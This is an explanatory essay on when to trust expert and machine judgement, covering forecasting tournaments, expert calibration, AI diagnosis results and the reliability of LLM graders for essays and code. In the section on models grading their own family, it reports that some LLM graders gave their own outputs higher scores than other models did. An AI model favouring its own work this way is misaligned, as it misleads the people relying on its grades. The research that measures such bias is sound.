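Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert's forecasts were only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than everyone. Neither qualifications nor access to classified information distinguished the better forecasters from the worse, so a newspaper editor who chose pundits by their credentials would have gained very little.

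The forecasters' style of thinking affected their accuracy. Tetlock called one group hedgehogs because they applied one big idea to everything and often called events certain or impossible. The other group, the foxes, used many ideas and hedged more. The hedgehogs did worse than chance, while the foxes beat chance and sometimes the rule of predicting more of the same, though not by much. Audiences may well prefer hedgehogs because they sound surer.

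Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, partly defends the experts. The questions had no absurd options, such as growth of a million per cent, which knowledgeable people would have ruled out but random guessers might have chosen. The experts probably gave many answers off the top of their heads, and they faced no public embarrassment if they were wrong. Tetlock's separate work on accountability suggests that having to answer for a view can change how people think. But neither excuse explains why the experts did so poorly against simple extrapolation, which takes no thought. Collins also finds it odd that they did no better in their own specialities.

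Forecasters did better in a later tournament, which IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group answered hundreds of geopolitical questions. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, as AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes, and the team's best members became known as superforecasters. The results show that some people are reliably better than others at forecasts of under a year, and that the way to find them is to score their forecasts. They don't show that anyone can forecast ten years ahead, because the questions generally concerned events between a month and a year away.

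### When experience makes people skilled

Experience seems to have done little for Tetlock's experts, but it clearly helps chess players. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying faulty intuitions, while Gary Klein had spent his studying firefighters and others whose intuitions were often excellent. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions under which a professional's intuition deserves trust.

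First, the environment has to be regular enough to contain valid cues. A burning building usually shows some sign that it is about to collapse, but there is probably no public sign that a share price is about to rise, because buyers would already have pushed it up. Second, the person must have had the chance to learn the cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in one neonatal unit could spot life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. They had seen many babies who looked sick and had soon found out which ones really were.

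Weather forecasters make explicit predictions about tomorrow's rain and find out the next day whether they were right. Gardner and Tetlock rank them among the best-calibrated professionals. When they give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Beyond about a week, their forecasts are little better than a coin toss.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he gave them the disease and his track record would have looked excellent. Dawes describes a milder case in admissions, where a student the tutors favour may do well partly because of the programme that admitted her.

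Experts also tend to be skilled at only some of the tasks in their job. An auditor who is good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. They add that confidence is a poor guide to who has the skill, because people can't tell by introspection whether an intuition came from experience or from a mental shortcut. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt sure that he could pick out future officers, and he still felt sure after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless.

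An essay examiner gets plenty of practice, but no later event shows her that a mark was wrong. Reading 5,000 essays will make her quicker and perhaps more consistent. Whether she becomes more accurate depends on feedback, which can only come from other examiners.

### Scoring experts before using their answers

A government that wants to know when a volcano might erupt can't wait twenty years for its experts to build a track record. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a procedure, known as the classical model, that produces a small one in an afternoon. Analysts first write "seed" questions from the experts' field whose answers the analysts know, or soon will, but the experts don't. Each expert gives a range of plausible values for every seed question and then for the questions the government wants answered.

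Suppose three volcanologists answer ten seed questions with ranges that they are 90% sure contain the true value, so about one true value in ten should fall outside each expert's ranges. Anna misses once. Ben misses five times, which would happen less than 0.2% of the time if his ranges deserved 90% confidence. Carla never misses, but her ranges are too wide to be informative. The model multiplies a score for statistical accuracy (how well the true values fit the stated probabilities) by a score for informativeness (how narrow the ranges are). Anna therefore gets most of the weight in the final answer, Carla gets a little, and Ben may get none. The real calculation uses several points in each range but follows the same principle.

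In 33 professional studies since 2006, 227 of the 320 experts had accuracy scores below 0.05, the usual cut-off for rejecting the idea that their probabilities were sound. Yet 25 studies had at least one expert with an acceptable score. Weighting experts' answers by performance gave the best combined score in 26 studies, ahead of two simpler ways of averaging the answers. It also did better when researchers set the weights using some seed questions and tested them on others, though its accuracy scores fell. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who practise the method, so an independent test would be welcome.

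In the few studies that asked experts to rank one another, the rankings were negatively correlated with performance. General knowledge quizzes don't predict who will do well on questions from the field, so the seed questions have to resemble the real task. A language model could take Cooke's test too, provided that the answers weren't in its training data.

Track records can make a group less accurate if people start copying the top performers too soon. In Huang's simulation, agents estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each agent tosses the coin once a round and updates its estimate, some more erratically than others. Everyone can see everyone else's complete and correct record of predictions. In one version, the agents rely only on their own tosses. In the other, they also blend in the views of those with the best records. The second group ended up less accurate, and its most respected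 members were less likely to be the real experts, because it settled too early on the opinions of a few. The simulation is a very simplified picture of science, but it gives a good reason for Cooke's practice of not showing experts one another's answers.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a doctor has made 100 diagnoses that later tests confirmed, without a single error. Her true error rate could still be above zero, since she may have been lucky. If she errs with probability *p* and the cases are independent, her chance of a clean run of *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with her record, set that chance at 5%:

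(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* cases with no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For the doctor with 100 error-free cases, that is about 3%.

A hospital can build a much longer record for a model by testing it on old cases. It can give the model only what was known at the time about 10,000 patients whose diagnoses are now settled, then score the answers. If the model makes no errors, the upper limit on its error rate falls to 0.03%. A doctor with ten confirmed cases a week would need almost twenty years to build a record that long.

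| Record | Clean cases | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 100 | 3% |
| Model, replayed cases | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| The same model on a rare disease that appears 20 times in the replay | 20 | about 15% |
| New model version, not yet tested | 0 | no limit |

The last two rows show how quickly the advantage can disappear. The rule assumes that the new case comes from the same population as the old ones. If the 10,000 patients were all adults and the hospital starts treating children, the model has no track record on children. The doctor has the same problem in principle, but she may notice that a case is unfamiliar and call a colleague. Klein regards this as a mark of real expertise. Whether a given model does something similar has to be tested separately.

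A new version of the model is in effect a new judge. It may be better on average and still fail on cases that the old one got right. The hospital can rerun the 10,000 cases overnight, which it couldn't do with a new doctor. But the results can mislead, as benchmark results can, if the model saw the cases in training or the developer used them to choose between versions. A version chosen this way may have scored well partly by luck. Among 1,000 people who each guess ten coin tosses, about one will get all ten right, and that person is no more likely than the others to guess the eleventh correctly.

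When a judge has made some errors, its true error rate can be estimated only as a range. For a doctor with 10 errors in 100 cases, the range is roughly 4% to 16%. For a model with 900 errors in 10,000 cases, it is about 8.4% to 9.6%. The model's estimate is far more precise, but because its range falls within the doctor's, these figures are not enough to conclude that the model is the better diagnostician.

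### Recent AI records in forecasting and diagnosis

Forecasting gives the cleanest comparison between people and language models, since an event that hasn't happened yet can't be in a model's training data. ForecastBench, a contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks models and people the same kinds of questions and scores their forecasts as the outcomes become known. In October 2025 the institute reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. By then the leading models had overtaken the general public. If the trend continued in a straight line, models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, give or take about a year. GPT-4.5 is now an old model, so the gap may have closed already.

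An AI system from Mantic, a British start-up, finished eighth among several hundred entrants in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament. But one tournament is a short record, and its questions covered only a few months.

AI results in diagnosis look more dramatic but are harder to interpret. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an exercise where the diagnostician asks questions and orders tests before deciding. Their best system diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly, while 21 practising physicians averaged 20% on the cases they tried.

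The physicians had to work without the colleagues, reference books and search engines that doctors normally turn to for a baffling case. The journal also publishes such cases because they are unusual, so the results are weak evidence about diagnosing common complaints such as a sore throat. Although the correct diagnoses were known, the scores partly depended on another language model, which used a rubric written by physicians to decide whether each answer matched the published diagnosis.

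Brodeur and colleagues came closer to ordinary practice in *Superhuman Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician*, first released in December 2024. For randomly selected patients at a Boston emergency department, they compared second opinions from OpenAI's o1 model with those of attending physicians at three points between arrival and admission. The model did better, most clearly at the start, when the least information was available. But it worked from other clinicians' written records, so, as with the Hodgkin's biopsies, people had already decided what to look at and write down.

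These results are good evidence that current models can match or beat experts on some questions with known answers. Essay marking has no such answers, so the results are poor evidence about it. Whether a strong record is enough to justify deferring to a machine is a separate question.

### Broken legs and abandoned formulas

Even the strongest advocates of formulas have to allow for exceptions, and Meehl gave the standard example. A formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would set the prediction aside, because the formula doesn't account for broken legs, which are too rare to have been included.

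People are too quick to see "broken legs", the unusual facts that justify overriding a formula. An admissions tutor who overrides the formula whenever an applicant seems special will occasionally be right and will remember those occasions. Dawes suggests writing down every prediction in advance, so that the failures are as easy to recall as the successes. A university could do the same with overrides. If the tutor's judgments in those cases prove more accurate than the formula's predictions, she is spotting real broken legs.

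Dawes also knew of a hospital that tried Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis and then dropped it because it made obvious errors. The formula had a better record than clinicians did, but it made errors that a clinician would have avoided. Presumably nobody kept a similar list of the errors that clinicians made and the formula didn't.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied this reaction in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In some of their experiments, participants used admissions data to predict how well business students would do. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how accurate they were. Everyone then chose whether to stake a bonus on the model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than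 the model's. In later experiments, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

In other experiments, people seem to prefer advice from algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), asked people to estimate things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then let them revise their estimates after receiving advice. People moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. This preference was weaker when the choice was between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional national security forecasters relied less on the algorithm than laypeople did, which made their estimates less accurate.

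The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were also happier with the model before they saw it err. So people may trust an algorithm too much at first and too little after seeing a few errors. Neither attitude has much to do with how often the algorithm is right compared with the alternative. Kahneman and Klein also warn that people supervising an algorithm tend to become passive and less vigilant, so they may miss the broken leg they are supposed to notice.

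Castelo, Bos and Lehmann also found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019) that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective. Most parents probably see marking an essay as subjective. The candidate's mother might then distrust the LLM grader's 25 but accept an algorithm's weather forecast. Here she would have a good reason to treat them differently, since only the forecast comes with a record she can check.

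## Grading where the only yardstick is other graders

The candidate's mother could ask whether the examiner's earlier marks were upheld on appeal, but an appeal usually means another examiner reads the script. If the university later compared exam marks with degree results, those results would also be marks that somebody gave to essays. The track record of an examiner or an LLM grader is therefore mostly a record of agreement with other examiners.

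### How far human graders disagree

In the study reported in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (Klein and Hart, 1968), 16 American law schools set the same one-hour question in their Contracts exams. Seventeen professors sent in five answers from each school, then graded copies of all 80 on a five-point scale without a scoring guide. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, reports that the consistency of a single professor's grades was .58, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means that one professor's grade does not help predict another's. The consistency of the average of all 17 grades was .96, so a second panel of 17 similar professors would have produced almost the same averages.

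Clemens Hufeld ran a more recent test with a German mock law exam, which Nagl also describes. Fifteen or sixteen markers graded each of 15 scripts, using a model solution but no scheme for allocating points. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average, which would be about 11 marks on the candidate's 30-mark essay. The gap is partly due to the number of markers, because a larger group is more likely to include someone very harsh or very generous. If the marks followed a bell curve, two markers picked at random would differ by about two points, though a candidate could still get one of the extreme markers.

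Testing organisations have long known about the problem. In 1961 the Educational Testing Service, which runs many American admissions tests, published *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, by Diederich, French and Carlton. They had many judges grade the same student papers and found that more than half the variability in grades came from random error or individual readers' preferences.

More detailed marking instructions help. In another German mock exam, the spread between markers was 5.25 points without a point scheme and 2.94 with one, although the two figures come from different groups of markers. Exam organisations also train markers on common scripts and have two people mark the same work independently. To catch markers who are becoming harsher or more lenient, they slip in scripts with "known" scores, which were themselves settled by other markers.

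Graders disagree about code as well as essays. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) studied an exam in which 570 students wrote computer vision code. Two people marked each submission, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35. The average difference depended on the pair of graders, and was 0.85 marks for one pair and 3.55 for another.

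### How a model can match a professor better than a colleague does

To see what such figures imply for an LLM grader, we can split each law professor's grade into two parts. The first is the consensus, which is the average grade a very large panel of similar professors would give, and the second is the professor's deviation from it. A consistency of .58 means that 58% of the variation in a professor's grades comes from the consensus and 42% from the deviations.

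When several professors' grades are averaged, the consensus stays the same, while the deviations partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the consistency of the average of *k* graders, where *r* is the consistency of one:

consistency of the average = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For 17 professors with *r* = .58, this is 9.86 ÷ 10.28, or .96, which matches the figure for the law professors.

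Two professors' grades correlate at only about .58, because both professors deviate from the consensus. A machine that reported the consensus perfectly would correlate with one professor's grades at the square root of .58, or about .76. The correlation couldn't be higher, because the machine has no way to predict that professor's own deviations. The machine would therefore match a professor much better than a colleague does.

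A less impressive machine could also agree with one professor more closely than a colleague does. If its correlation with the consensus is *c*, its correlation with that professor is *c* × .76, which is higher than the colleague's whenever *c* is above .76. This is a real achievement, because a typical professor's correlation with the consensus is .76.

Researchers can make a machine look better than it is by comparing it with a panel's average while comparing the humans with one another. Suppose *c* is only .70, so the machine tracks the consensus less well than a typical professor. Its correlation with the average of the 17 professors would still be about .69, which looks good beside the correlation of .58 between two professors.

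Nagl finds that published comparisons are rarely like for like. In BenGER, a set of German legal cases that he helped build, an LLM grader's marks correlated at .76 with the average of three human reviewers, while the consistency of a single reviewer was .63. By the reasoning above, another reviewer of the same quality would correlate at about .73 with that average. The model therefore seems to be about as good as a reviewer, although comparing .76 with .63 makes it look better.

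So far we have treated the consensus as the right answer, but the professors might all like something irrelevant, such as length. Suppose that of the 58% of variation from the consensus, 38 percentage points reflect the answers' merit and 20 reflect a shared liking for long answers that is unrelated to merit. These figures are invented, but they show how three machines would compare.

| What the machine measures perfectly | Correlation with one professor |
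|---|---|
| Merit plus the professors' liking for length | .76 |
| Merit alone | .62 |
| Length alone | .45 |

The machine that ignores length is the best grader, but it scores worse against the professors' grades than the machine that shares their bias about length. A word counter also scores surprisingly well. Asking more professors doesn't solve the problem, since they all have the same bias. The average of all 17 would have a consistency of .96, but its correlation with merit would be only .79.

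Real graders seem to share some biases of this kind. According to Nagl, human grades rise with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon, and LLM graders also tend to favour long answers. But some of what graders agree on is clearly relevant. Linn, Klein and Hart (1970) found in *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades* that high grades on law school answers went with writing about the major issues rather than minor ones and with arguing both sides. A long answer may also be long because it covers more of the issues.

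An exam board can tell these explanations apart by padding an essay with half a page that historians agree adds nothing. If the LLM grader then gives the essay a higher mark, it is rewarding length, even if its marks closely match the examiners'.

### From agreement rates to the alternative annotator test

Most early research on LLM graders looked only at agreement. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked people and OpenAI's GPT-4 which of two chatbot answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, while the people agreed with one another 81% of the time. The result helped make LLM graders popular. As the law professors show, a model can have a higher agreement rate than a human colleague and still be an imperfect or even biased judge.

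Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a more careful comparison, the alternative annotator test. It asks whether a model could take the place of one member of a group of human markers. For essays, it would work like this:

1. At least three examiners and the LLM grader independently mark the same batch of essays.
2. The researcher sets one examiner aside and, for each essay, checks whether her mark or the LLM grader's is closer to the marks of the remaining examiners.
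3. The researcher counts the share of essays on which the LLM grader was at least as close, and the share on which the examiner was. A tie counts for both.
4. A statistical test checks whether the LLM grader's share is higher than the examiner's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the time and money that the model saves, and Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the humans are experts.
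5. The researcher repeats this for every examiner, correcting for the number of tests. The LLM grader passes if it wins against at least half of them.

For example, suppose three examiners give an essay 17, 18 and 22, and the LLM grader gives it 19. The first examiner and the LLM grader are each compared with the other two marks, 18 and 22. Her 17 is three marks away from them on average and the LLM grader's 19 is two away, so the LLM grader wins. It ties with the second examiner, since both are 2.5 marks from the others on average. It beats the third, whose mark is 4.5 away on average, while the LLM grader's is 1.5 away.

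This is fairer than comparing a model with a panel's average, because the examiner and the model are held to the same standard. But the allowance can make the test quite lenient. If there are no ties and the batch is large, a grader can pass against an expert by being closer on just over 40% of the essays. Passing is also easier when the examiners disagree a lot. Nagl mentions an LLM grader for Swiss law exams that passed against three experts whose agreement with each other was only .49, where 1 is perfect. If the examiners share a preference for longer essays, a grader with the same preference has an advantage.

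In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) applied the test to 631 answers from German economics and medical education. Students had written these reasoned responses using information they found online. Two to five people had already scored the answers on 103 criteria. Models passed the test on 90 of them, and replacing one person with the best-performing model and prompt maintained or improved agreement on 91.

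The models were all open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so a university could mark work without sending it to an outside company. But Baumartz and colleagues tried 523 combinations of models and prompts, so some of the winners probably did well partly by luck. The researchers still recommend checking models against human ratings.

### Where LLM graders do well and where they fail

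In the computer vision exam, Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the LLM grader closest to the two human graders. Its totals differed from the average of theirs by 1.64 marks on average, while the two humans differed from each other by 2.61. Habibullah and colleagues point out that this comparison favours the model, because averaging two people's marks removes some of their errors. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a third person as good as the first two would be about 2.26 marks from their average, which is still further away than Gemini.

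OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 2.43, which is better than the 2.61 but worse than the 2.26. Habibullah and colleagues also tested each model as the third of three graders, and found GPT-5.5 level with a human grader and Gemini 3 Flash ahead of one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was worse than a human grader, at 3.54. These were recent and capable models, so general ability doesn't seem to guarantee good marking. Extended reasoning might have helped, but the researchers ran GPT-5.5 and Claude without it.

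The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect on some models. The researchers added a short preamble telling the models to be harsh, award the minimum defensible score and never give partial credit if the code didn't run. Fourteen of 17 open-weight models then differed from the human average by at least 8 marks out of 35, and three gave almost everybody zero. The leading commercial models became stricter but continued to grade. An instructor who wanted slightly tougher marking could easily have written such a preamble.

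On a machine learning exam taken by 1,038 students, the same preamble made ten of the 17 models less accurate and seven more accurate. Most models had been too generous on this exam, so the instruction to grade harshly partly offset their generosity. A good agreement figure therefore applies only to the model, prompt and exam used to measure it. An exam board that changed any of them would need to measure agreement again.

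As a remedy, the researchers gave five small open-weight models a little extra training on about 3,900 graded answers from the two exams. The models then did at least as well as a human grader, and harsh preambles had almost no effect. But the training rewarded the models for reproducing the graders' marks, so they may also have learned any bad habits the graders shared.

The evidence from law, which is closer to history essays, is more mixed. Open-weight models that graded German criminal law papers without a model solution or rubric gave marks with almost no relation to the human ones. Specific guidance usually helps. On four American law school finals, GPT-5's marks had a correlation with the professors' of .66 to .80 with a bare prompt, and .78 to .93 when the professor's rubric was added. Nagl considers task-specific guidance the most effective way to improve agreement, though he notes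 exceptions. A grading scheme and a model solution improved GPT-5's agreement on one set of German exams but made GPT-5.1's worse.

One of the most worrying failures he describes comes from Poland, where language models wrote three rulings for the exam for the board that hears public procurement appeals. The official committee failed all three for fundamental errors, scoring them between 8 and 37 out of 100. An LLM grader that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them between 85 and 90. Three rulings are a tiny sample, but an exam for appeal judges ought to catch errors of this kind.

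In a Thai study, the grading rules could be read in more than one way, and three examiners disagreed about what scores the same answers deserved. Of 26 LLM graders, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority's defensible reading. The models would compare well with the average examiner, but a history candidate with an unusual, well-argued essay might need the one examiner who sees its merit.

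Studies that Baumartz and colleagues review suggest that models agree with people more about facts and definitions than about inference or context. Whether an essay mentions the alliance system is a question of fact, while whether it sustains an argument is closer to a question of inference or context. Judging a grader by its average agreement over a whole rubric is therefore risky, because high agreement on the easy criteria can hide low agreement on the criterion that decides the top band.

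LLM graders aren't consistently lenient or harsh. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 26 industry experts in scoring explanations of how risky different types of merchant are for payment companies. The models' scores were on average 0.46 points higher on a ten-point scale. But several studies of student essays found that models gave lower marks than people did. Researchers who report only correlations can easily miss leniency. Overrating every essay by the same amount doesn't change the correlation with human marks, but it lets people pass who should fail.

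### What the human yardstick leaves out

Comparing a new measure with an established one tests what measurement theorists call convergent validity. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that researchers have relied too heavily on this test. They identify four assumptions behind the enthusiasm for LLM graders: that the models can stand in for human judgement, that they are capable evaluators, that their use can scale up, and that they save money. They object to the first mainly because the human judgements may not be valid themselves.

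Much of the research concerns computer-generated text, such as summaries of news articles. Reviews of how people evaluated such text found that instructions were vague and that researchers defined the criteria differently or not at all. A model's scores can correlate well with the human scores even if no one knows what the human scores measure. According to work cited by Chehbouni and colleagues, uncertainty among the human judges can even make the correlation look artificially high.

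SummEval is a popular collection of human ratings of summaries. Three later papers used it to compare LLM graders with people on fluency, as they claimed, but the models and the people had different tasks. SummEval's annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries side by side, and their instructions defined fluency as well-written and grammatical sentences. One paper wrote its own definition of fluency for the model, one gave no definition, and one used the original but added the word "disfluency", which refers to a problem with speech. The papers also used different scales, including 1 to 3 and 1 to 100, and none showed the model five summaries at once.

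Models may also reinterpret a criterion even when the instructions are clear. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that models mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance. Theorists would say that the scores lack discriminant validity, because a score for one quality partly measures another. In the essay, a candidate who writes elegant sentences might get extra marks for her use of evidence. An exam board could check for this by making the prose clumsier without changing the evidence and seeing which marks fall.

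Defenders of LLM graders could fairly argue that examiners have the same faults and schools use them anyway, so it would be odd to hold a model to a standard no person meets. This argument bears on whether to use a model or an examiner, but it doesn't make agreement between them better evidence that either is right.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) turns the criticism into 45 questions, on five cards, for people who use language models as judges (LLJs). The table shows how an exam board might use each card.

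| Card | Some of what it asks | What the exam board might report |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What is the task, who is the evaluation for, and how does it affect different groups? | Final marks for 17-year-olds, some of whom write in a second language |
| Evaluation criteria | What do the criteria measure, who validated them, what do they miss and whose values do they embed? | What "sustained argument" means, and whether the rubric undervalues unusual essays |
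| Prototyping | Which models and prompts did you try, did you include hard cases, and when did you stop? | All 40 prompts the board tried, including the 39 it dropped |
| Pipeline | Which model version and settings did you use, what was the prompt, and how do you compute the score? | The exact version, the full prompt and the rule for adding up marks |
| Evaluation | What did you compare the scores with, what are the results before averaging, and what harm could errors do? | Agreement for each criterion and type of school, and the number of pass or fail decisions that would change |

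The prototyping card would show readers whether the board had picked its published result from 40 attempts. The criteria card includes the question of whether to evaluate at all, which people rarely consider once they have bought the software. Completed cards would give outsiders specific claims to check and show them which checks the board had skipped. But filling in the cards doesn't make a grader valid, and a careless board could write something in every box.

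### When another opinion adds evidence

If one examiner's mark is uncertain, asking more people may not help. Goldman argues that the number of people who agree can be misleading, giving the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Someone who has heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more by asking a thousand followers, even if the guru is usually right and his followers are therefore usually right too.

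The point isn't limited to blind followers. Suppose two examiners, Xenia and Yusuf, both say that an essay belongs in the top band. The strength of their combined evidence is the product of two ratios:

(chance that Xenia says so if it is true ÷ chance that she says so if it is false) × (chance that Yusuf agrees with her if it is true ÷ chance that he agrees with her if it is false)

Suppose Xenia is right 80% of the time either way, so the first ratio is .8 ÷ .2, or 4. If Yusuf is just as good and works independently, the second ratio is also 4, and together they multiply the odds by 16. If Yusuf always copies Xenia, the second ratio is 1 ÷ 1 and his agreement adds nothing. His agreement also adds nothing if he follows her 40% of the time, as long as he is no less likely to do so when she is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

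Yusuf can add something without being completely independent. He might read Xenia's reasons, look for objections she missed and agree only after answering them. If he agreed with her 90% of the time when she was right and 60% when she was wrong, the second ratio would be 1.5 and the odds would go up by a factor of 6. He needs some chance of catching her mistakes, which he may not have if he has already seen her mark and been drawn towards it.

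The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people who know nothing about the links between experts may assume there are none. Goldman replied that experts in the same field very often learn from the same third party. This seems right for examiners, who may have trained under the same senior colleague, and even more plausible for language models.

How much a larger panel helps depends on whether its judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose five judges each decide whether an essay belongs in the top band, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right in 94% of cases. If the judges are copies of one another, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge. If they behave like copies on half of the essays and independently on the rest, the majority is right 87% of the time.

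Unanimous verdicts are even more misleading. When five independent judges of this quality all agree, they are right 99.9% of the time. Five copies of one such judge always agree, but they are wrong on about one essay in five. A head teacher who sees five matching verdicts can't tell which kind of panel produced them.

### Panels of language models

Running the same model five times is close to using a panel of copies, because any bias in the model will affect all five runs. Using five different models is better, but Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) point out in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that models from different companies may still learn from overlapping texts and similar human preferences. They call it "correlation collapse" when a panel looks confident because its members share a bias.

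Researchers tested panels of five to 17 models on five sets of questions, such as which of two answers people preferred and whether a text contained made-up claims. The majority verdict was wrong between 19% and 37% of the time. The highest error rate came from a panel of five and the next highest, 34%, from a panel of 17, so adding models does not guarantee fewer errors. The 34% figure is for questions about which chatbot answer people preferred, where "wrong" only means disagreeing with a person's preference.

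Ba and colleagues also ranked the panel's verdicts by risk of error, based on how divided the panel was, how far each model's confidence differed from what the other models' answers would predict, and how much the verdicts changed after irrelevant alterations, such as swapping the order of the two answers. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the error rate was 23% overall but only 6% for the half of the verdicts ranked safest. On the questions about preferred answers, even the safest half had an error rate of about 20%.

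An exam board could use such warning signs to decide which essays need a human examiner. The signs are less useful for catching a bias that all the models share and that persists after swapping or rewording. For example, if all the models rate long essays higher, their verdicts on a long essay will match whatever order the essays are presented in.

Simple voting also treats every model as equally good. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes a method that estimates how much weight each model deserves by comparing the models' choices between pairs of texts, without any human marks. It gave better rankings than plain averaging on standard tests. The weights were closely related to how often a model contradicted itself, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and then C to A. Contradictions are a good reason to distrust a judge, but consistency is only weak evidence that a judge is good. A model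 that always preferred the longer essay would never contradict itself, so it might get a large weight.

High agreement within a panel of models is therefore weak evidence on its own. Nagl cites a study of Brazilian exams for magistrates in which the models' agreement with one another was .98, where 1 is perfect, but the researchers didn't compare the models with people. In work that Baumartz and colleagues review, models also agreed among themselves more than human graders did. Models may well have less noise than human graders, but their agreement could also be a sign that they make the same mistakes.

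Choosing graders that differ from each other seems to help more than adding more graders. One study in the same review found that combining models wasn't enough, but that pairing two with opposing biases improved the results. An exam board that wants a second grader would probably do better with a moderately good one that makes different mistakes from the first than with an excellent one that makes the same mistakes. The board can find out whether their mistakes differ only by comparing the graders on scripts that careful human examiners have already marked.

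### Models that grade their own family

In the study of merchant risk, Wang and colleagues had five models write the explanations and then grade all of them, including their own. For each model, they compared the score it gave its own work with the average score from the other four. A model that simply wrote better explanations wouldn't look biased on this measure, because the other models would also give it high scores.

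| Model | Its score for its own work, compared with the other models' average |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.77 |
| Grok 4 | +0.71 |
| Perplexity Sonar | +0.21 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.31 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.33 |

Three of the five models favoured their own texts. When the researchers hid the authors' names, the differences in grades shrank by about a quarter on average but kept the same direction, so visible names explain only part of the effect. A model may recognise its own style, or it may give higher grades to any text with the qualities it was trained to produce.

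The negative scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet may reflect accuracy rather than excessive modesty. These two look too hard on themselves compared with the other models, but the models as a group were more generous than the human experts, and these two came closest to the experts' scores. All five models are now old, and one task in one industry can't show how their successors would behave.

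The same preference could extend to models that share a developer or training data. Ba and colleagues cite evidence that models from the same family tend to vote alike. If a developer uses one of its models to grade another, the grader may approve faults it would have produced itself, and adding three more models from the family could make the approval unanimous.

Exam boards might face this problem too. If some candidates write their coursework with a chatbot from the same model family as the LLM grader, their essays could get higher marks than equally good ones by candidates who wrote their own. To find out, the board could have examiners mark a mix of both kinds of essay without knowing which were which, then check whether the LLM grader was more generous than the examiners only on the chatbot-written ones.

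## The assumption that a judge is trying to be accurate

An exam board can test an examiner on several hundred scripts, but a candidate's mark depends on a single reading of her essay. If the examiner read it at midnight with the television on, the examiner's good record on other scripts is little comfort. When the candidate's mother trusts the mark, she therefore assumes both that the examiner is competent and that the examiner tried to get this mark right, although she didn't see the effort and can't ask about it.

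### Hardwig on an expert's character

Hardwig spelled out this assumption in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), arguing that the reliability of a layperson's belief depends on the reliability of the expert's character. Rolin's *Trust in Science* lists the four qualities Hardwig thought a trustworthy expert needs. The right-hand column below applies them to the essay.

| Quality | What it requires | An examiner who lacks it |
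|---|---|---|
| Honesty | She believes her verdict and has the reasons she claims to have | Makes up a comment to go with a mark she guessed |
| Competence | She knows what counts as a good reason in the field | Mistakes a list of dates for an argument |
| Conscientiousness | She does the work carefully | Skims pages three and four |
| Self-assessment | She knows how far her knowledge goes | Marks a passage on Ottoman finances without suspecting that she is out of her depth |

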